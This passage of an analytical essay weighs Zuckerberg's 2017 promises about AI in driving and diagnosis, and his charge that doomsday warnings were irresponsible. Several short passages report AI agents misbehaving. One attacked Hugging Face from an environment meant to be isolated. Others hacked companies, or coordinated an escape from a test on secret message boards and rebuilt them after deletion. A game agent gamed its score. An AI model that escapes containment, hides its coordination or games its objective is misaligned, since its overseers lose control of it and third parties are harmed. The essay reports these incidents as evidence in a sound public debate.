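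### 1,614 authorised devices

The number of medical AI products has grown greatly since Zuckerberg spoke. Yearly figures in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) add up to about 88 FDA authorisations by the end of 2017. By September 2026 the total was 1,614, including 1,230 devices for radiology. None used a language model or other generative AI, and in August the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should regulate devices that do.

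Authorisation is weak evidence that a device helps patients. For all but 61 of the 1,614 devices, the maker had to show that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a new clinical trial. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every device on the FDA's list in December 2025. They could link 34 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

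Three is probably too low, because the search relied on trial links in the FDA's summaries and would miss any trials they omit. Some devices also do simple jobs, such as sharpening an image, that nobody would test for an effect on death rates. But even if the true number were several times higher, the vast majority of devices would still be untested in this way. The FDA has only recently begun to address part of this gap. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), an American healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use.

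### No national count of misdiagnoses

The strong reading, which depends on national figures, is harder to test for diagnosis than for cars, because the United States counts road deaths every year but has only occasional estimates of diagnostic errors. Sánchez cites one estimate that about 12 million American adults a year experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care, and another that 795,000 people a year die or are permanently disabled because of a wrong or late diagnosis. These estimates measure different things by different methods, so comparing them can't show a trend.

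Death rates from particular diseases are hard to connect to diagnosis by AI. The American death rate from breast cancer, for example, has been falling since 1989, mainly because of better treatment and ordinary screening, so a further fall in the 2020s would not show that AI had caused it.

### Drugs and access to care

Zuckerberg also said that AI was already matching patients with suitable drugs. The best-known product of that kind in 2017 was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that it agreed with doctors' decisions in only 33% of cases in Denmark and 12% of stomach cancer cases in China. Such low agreement is a poor sign for a program that hospitals bought to give expert advice, though it does not prove that the program was wrong.

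His hope that AI would bring care to people who lacked it has better support, at least on a small scale. In a randomised trial of 164 young Americans with diabetes, Wolf and colleagues (2024) offered some an automatic AI eye test during an ordinary clinic visit and referred the others to an eye specialist. Everyone offered the AI test completed the examination, compared with 22% of those referred. The AI could widen access without outperforming a specialist, because most of the referred patients never saw one. The trial did not measure whether the extra tests saved anyone's sight.

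### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because AI would be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years ended last month, and radiologists are still needed. Eisemann and colleagues describe a shortage of them in screening programmes, and American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Gommers says that MASAI does not support replacing radiologists.

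Hinton was closer to the truth about reading images, at least in breast screening. The PRAIM researchers calculated that if no human had looked at the 57% of mammograms that the software labelled normal, radiologists would have missed only 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. But his advice was to stop training radiologists, who also examine patients, perform procedures and advise colleagues. If hospitals had followed it, the present shortage of radiologists would be worse.

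### The verdict on diagnosis

Zuckerberg's promise of better diagnosis has come true in the weak sense. Even someone who dismisses every extra cancer detected in MASAI as overdiagnosis has to accept that radiologists did 44% fewer readings without a large rise in missed cancers. He also deserves slightly more credit than his own words suggest, because AI was not clearly improving diagnosis in 2017 and his forecast therefore required more than an existing success continuing.

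On the strong reading, there is no evidence that Zuckerberg has kept his promise. Nobody has shown that AI has lowered a country's death rate from any disease or its rate of misdiagnosis, and nobody has the figures needed to check the latter. Evidence of fewer deaths is unlikely to appear by his deadline of July 2027. Early detection of breast cancer, for example, usually takes years to affect the number of deaths, so a tumour that AI helps to find today will hardly change the national death rate by then.

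## The charge that doomsday warnings were irresponsible

Zuckerberg's complaint in 2017 was that people who warned of an AI catastrophe were putting safer cars and better diagnosis at risk. His argument had four steps:

1. AI will save lives on the road and in clinics.
2. People who warn of catastrophe will slow AI down.
3. Slowing AI down will cost some of those lives.
4. So nobody can give such warnings in good conscience.

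Waymo's injury figures and the Swedish screening trial support Zuckerberg's claim about AI's benefits, though only on a small scale so far. His claim that the warnings would slow AI is the weakest step in his argument.

### Did the warnings delay anything?

Musk was an odd person to accuse of holding back self-driving cars, because he was building them and had asked Facebook's head of AI research to suggest people he could hire. Metz writes that in 2018 Musk scolded reporters for paying too little attention to the deaths that self-driving technology could prevent. This was essentially Zuckerberg's argument. Musk's fear of AI had led him to help found OpenAI, which set out to build superintelligence with safeguards. OpenAI later released ChatGPT and set off a race among its rivals, so Musk's fear probably did more to speed up AI than to slow it down.

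Musk did ask for a regulator that could make companies pause, but he was afraid of a future AI with very general abilities. The programs that brake for a pedestrian or mark a spot on a mammogram each do one job. A government could restrict general AI without restricting these programs.

The best reply on Zuckerberg's behalf is that laws are rarely so precise. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, puts AI in many medical devices in the same "high-risk" class as software that screens job applicants. Makers of that medical AI will have to do extra testing and paperwork, which could delay useful products. But those rules apply to medical devices from August 2027 at the earliest, just after Zuckerberg's ten years end, and lawmakers wrote them mainly to prevent faulty products and unfair decisions. Some companies may have slowed down in anticipation, though that would be weak evidence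 about the effect of Musk's warnings.

There is little sign that the warnings turned politicians or the public against self-driving cars. Six weeks after the livestream, the US House of Representatives passed a bill to let carmakers put many more self-driving cars on the road. The bill stalled in the Senate, where opponents objected to weak safety rules and to limits on the right to sue. In early 2017, 78% of American drivers told the motoring organisation AAA that they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. By the end of the year, after Musk's speech to the governors, the figure had fallen to 63%. It rose to 73% in the spring of 2018, after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Crashes also led Uber and Cruise to stop driving their cars.

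The Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,500 AI medical devices since 2017. Warnings may still have made some investors or hospitals more cautious, but nobody seems to have shown that the warnings delayed either benefit.

Zuckerberg's claim about delay is stronger now than in 2017, because some medical tools, such as the Kenyan clinics' AI Consult, run on general language models. A slowdown in general AI could therefore delay better versions of these tools, though the existing ones would remain. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that companies are using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the technology's possible value, so they could gain more from it even if progress froze (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

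Even a warning that led to deaths through delay could be justified if it made a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a warning postponed the end of all American road deaths by a year, and about 37,500 people died as a result. The world had about 7.6 billion people in 2017, so the warning would save more lives than were lost, on average, if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about 1 in 200,000. This calculation is too easy to abuse, since anyone can justify almost any delay by imagining a large enough disaster. But it does show that, besides pointing to saved lives, Zuckerberg had to show that the danger was negligible or that warnings would do nothing to reduce it.

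### His reasons for calm in 2016

Zuckerberg had given some reasons in a Facebook post in January 2016, where he rejected the idea that cheaper computing would by itself produce AI beyond human intelligence. "We fundamentally do not understand how general learning works," he wrote, according to CNN's *Mark Zuckerberg says there's nothing to fear from artificial intelligence*. He thought AI that could learn on its own was still a long way off.

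Taken literally, his point about computing has held up fairly well. Today's language models needed new ideas as well as bigger computers. They are based on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published six weeks before the livestream. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

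But computing power also mattered more than his post suggested. In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI showed that language models' prediction errors fell smoothly as researchers increased model size, training data and computing power. Companies could then make much of their progress by spending more. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Meta expects to invest $135 billion to $145 billion this year, largely in AI infrastructure.

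The post was also a poor reason for calm, because engineers could build systems that learn many things without first understanding general learning. Zuckerberg came close to admitting this in 2018, when he told Congress that many of Facebook's AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand".

He gave another reason in an interview with the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*, saying that machines serve humans by default and would go on doing so "unless we really mess something up". Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* summarises his view as being that machines will overtake humans only if people program them to. But engineers do not write out the behaviour of a modern AI system line by line. They train it to score well on some measure, and it may do so in ways they did not intend. Metz describes an OpenAI system that learned to win points in a boat-racing video game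 by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats.

Zuckerberg also compared AI to aviation. He said people built aircraft first and made them safe afterwards, and would never have built one if they had put safety first. The history is roughly right. The US government began licensing pilots and aircraft in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, and investigators have learned from crashes ever since. Self-driving cars have followed a similar path.

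The comparison with aviation fails for an accident that allows no second try. People can learn from an air crash because it kills only those on board and perhaps some on the ground, but nobody could learn from an AI accident that killed everyone or permanently took control away from humans. Zuckerberg could answer that smaller accidents would come first and give people time to react. That may well be true, but it only helps if companies do react. Aviation regulators can ground a type of aircraft after a crash, and Musk wanted regulators to have much the same power over AI.

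### Superintelligence "in the next few years"

By July 2025 Zuckerberg no longer thought that such AI was far away. He said superintelligence was "in sight" and would "raise novel safety concerns" (Goldman 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*). In *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he predicted that people would be able to use it "in the next few years" and that its challenges would probably be greater than any "we've seen in our lifetimes".

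He still objected to the warnings. He found it "surprising" that talk among AI developers was "so filled with doom", and he could not understand why people who expected AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future". That is a fair question for Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) explains Anthropic's answer, a "race to the top" in which the company hopes to build the best systems to the highest safety standards so that competitors have to match them. That plan may fail, and it suits Anthropic's business, but it is at least consistent with thinking AI is dangerous.

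Zuckerberg's main argument has changed since 2017. He now says that fear of AI will lead people to put a few companies or governments in control of it, and that the safest course is to give superintelligence to everyone. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he is "more worried about centralization" than about the risks that others discuss. He also still argues against delay. He wrote in the August essay that slowing American model releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead, and Quartz (2026) reports that he wants policymakers to remove obstacles to AI breakthroughs, including new medicines.

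Concentrated power is a real danger, and one of his harshest critics agrees. But Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, whose author has a fiancé at Anthropic, points out that the essay never explains how to handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. The aviation comparison had the same gap ten years earlier. Wide access to good AI could help in some areas, such as computer security, where more people could find and repair the flaws that hackers exploit. It is much less clear that it would help against a pandemic, since one person could release a virus and billions would then have to protect themselves from it.

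### Customers, lawsuits and the call for pacing

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Altman and Musk supported him, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), but Zuckerberg did not. He replied that AI companies already face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, and that people won't want agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that "don't do what they ask". He added that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, for several months to make it safer, without first asking competitors to do the same.

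Customers will abandon an agent that books the wrong flight or deletes their files. But they have much less reason to object when an agent serves them well and harms somebody else, and they have no influence over a model that the company has not yet released. In the summer of 2026, for example, an internal OpenAI agent with no customers attacked the AI company Hugging Face from what OpenAI had meant to be an isolated testing environment.

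Liability covers some of this gap, because an outside victim can sue, but it works best when the company can afford to pay for the damage. A company that caused a global catastrophe could not pay for it, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. The threat of lawsuits is therefore weakest for the accidents that Musk warned about.

Competition could also make companies less careful. Yank-Jacobs argues that Meta, whose newest model ranks among the most capable, can now pressure more careful companies to keep up with it. Musk described much the same worry to the governors in 2017. Yank-Jacobs also devotes much of his article to Zuckerberg's record with social media. That record is a reason to distrust Zuckerberg's promises, but it does not show that his argument about incentives is wrong.

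The delay to Muse is good evidence in Zuckerberg's favour. Musk had said that a company that held back would get crushed, yet Meta held back and Muse still became popular. Zuckerberg has also said that Meta will use most of its computing power to serve people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Zuckerberg (2026) also recommended that companies bring in independent evaluators. These are reasonable precautions. But a company loses much less by delaying a product for a few months than by falling behind in a race to build the most powerful AI, so the delay does not show that companies would hold back when more was at stake.

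### His own AI chief's warning

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave his own warning. A mathematician at Anthropic had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, made with the company's AI model Claude. Wang credited the proof to "an alien mind that we don't understand", according to Lichtenberg. He wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He also found it hard to imagine humans controlling an AI a thousand times smarter than they are (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

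That is a doomsday warning, so Zuckerberg's 2017 criticism seems to apply to Wang, whom he hired to lead his AI work. Wang would probably disagree. He said that this future was "not inevitable" and praised Zuckerberg for the safety work at Meta and for his position on computing power. But Musk had not called catastrophe inevitable either when he spoke to the governors, and had asked them to help prevent it.

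### What nine quiet years prove

The absence of an AI catastrophe since 2017 is very weak evidence in Zuckerberg's favour. Suppose that someone in 2017 saw a 10% risk of catastrophe over the next 50 years, spread evenly. That is 0.2% a year, or 1.8% over nine years, so this person would have put the chance of nine years without a catastrophe at about 98%, only slightly below the 100% given by someone who saw no risk at all.

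The quiet therefore shifts the odds towards the person who saw no risk by a factor of only 100/98.2, or about 1.02. An observer who first thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the worried person a 49.5% chance instead of 50%. Most worried people also expected the danger to come with much more capable systems, so they would have expected even less trouble in the early years.

Nine years without a disaster do count against anyone who predicted an early one. A forecast of a 50% risk within ten years, again spread evenly, would have implied a 55% chance of getting this far safely, so the odds would have moved against it by a factor of about 1.8. Musk gave the governors no date, so his warning can't be tested this way. Like the vagueness of Zuckerberg's promises, the missing date made the warning safer to give and less informative.

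AI systems' behavior is better evidence than the lack of a catastrophe. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that models hacked other companies at least three times, and that one of the models was Meta's. Platformer reports that OpenAI's agents used secret message boards to coordinate their escape from a test, and set the boards up again after OpenAI deleted them.

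These incidents were far from catastrophic, and people who never worried about AI can reasonably call them early failures that engineers learn from. But they fit Musk's fears better than Zuckerberg's 2016 view that machines serve humans by default. If a worried person in 2017 thought such incidents twice as likely as a calm person did, their occurrence would double the odds that the worried person was right. That is a much larger shift than the quiet years produce in the other direction.

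### What researchers thought

The charge of irresponsibility also depends on what experts believed when Musk spoke. In March 2018 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that among AI scientists the case for worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) had already reported more concern than that in a survey of 352 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of AI better than humans at every task would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction. Almost half wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and only 12% wanted less.

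Only about a fifth of the researchers the team contacted replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Still, the typical respondent took the risk seriously, so it is not a fringe concern. Most respondents thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one, so they agreed with Zuckerberg about the benefits. But a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction is more than enough reason to warn people.

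When Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the median chance given to an outcome as bad as extinction was still 5%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more. Expectations about timing had changed more. Researchers in the earlier survey had given even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2061, and in 2023 that date was 2047.

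That survey is now three years old, a long time in AI. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, signed a statement asking the US government to prepare a way to slow AI development. The signatures show that many insiders are worried, but not what share, because people chose whether to sign. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, still says that companies should "run as fast as they can" unless they find that a product is unsafe. Experts remain divided, but some senior people at the companies that build AI now warn of catastrophe.

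The warnings may also have done some good. Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on AI's dangers, and by 2018 both OpenAI and DeepMind had teams working on AI safety. Musk doesn't deserve all the credit for this, since many researchers were worried before he was. He also exaggerated at times. At a meeting of AI researchers in January 2017, he said the world was heading for "either superintelligence or civilization ending", which was far more dramatic than the surveyed researchers' estimate of 5%.

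### Was Zuckerberg's understanding "limited"?

Musk's retort had some basis in what Zuckerberg had said in 2016. In comparing AI to aviation, Zuckerberg overlooked accidents that allow no second try, and his idea that machines overtake people only if programmed to do so was a poor description of systems that learn. But he was right that progress would take new ideas as well as faster computers. Musk attributed the speed of AI progress to the growth of hardware and programming talent, which was not obviously a more sophisticated view than Zuckerberg's.

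Zuckerberg also underestimated how soon very capable AI would arrive, but so did most of the researchers in the 2017 survey, who knew far more about the technology than Musk did. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told Metz in 2018 that he found both men's views extreme. He thought the threat was still some way off and that researchers should use the time to prepare. If misjudging the pace of AI shows a limited understanding, then Musk's understanding was limited too, because he made the same kind of mistake in his forecasts about self-driving cars.
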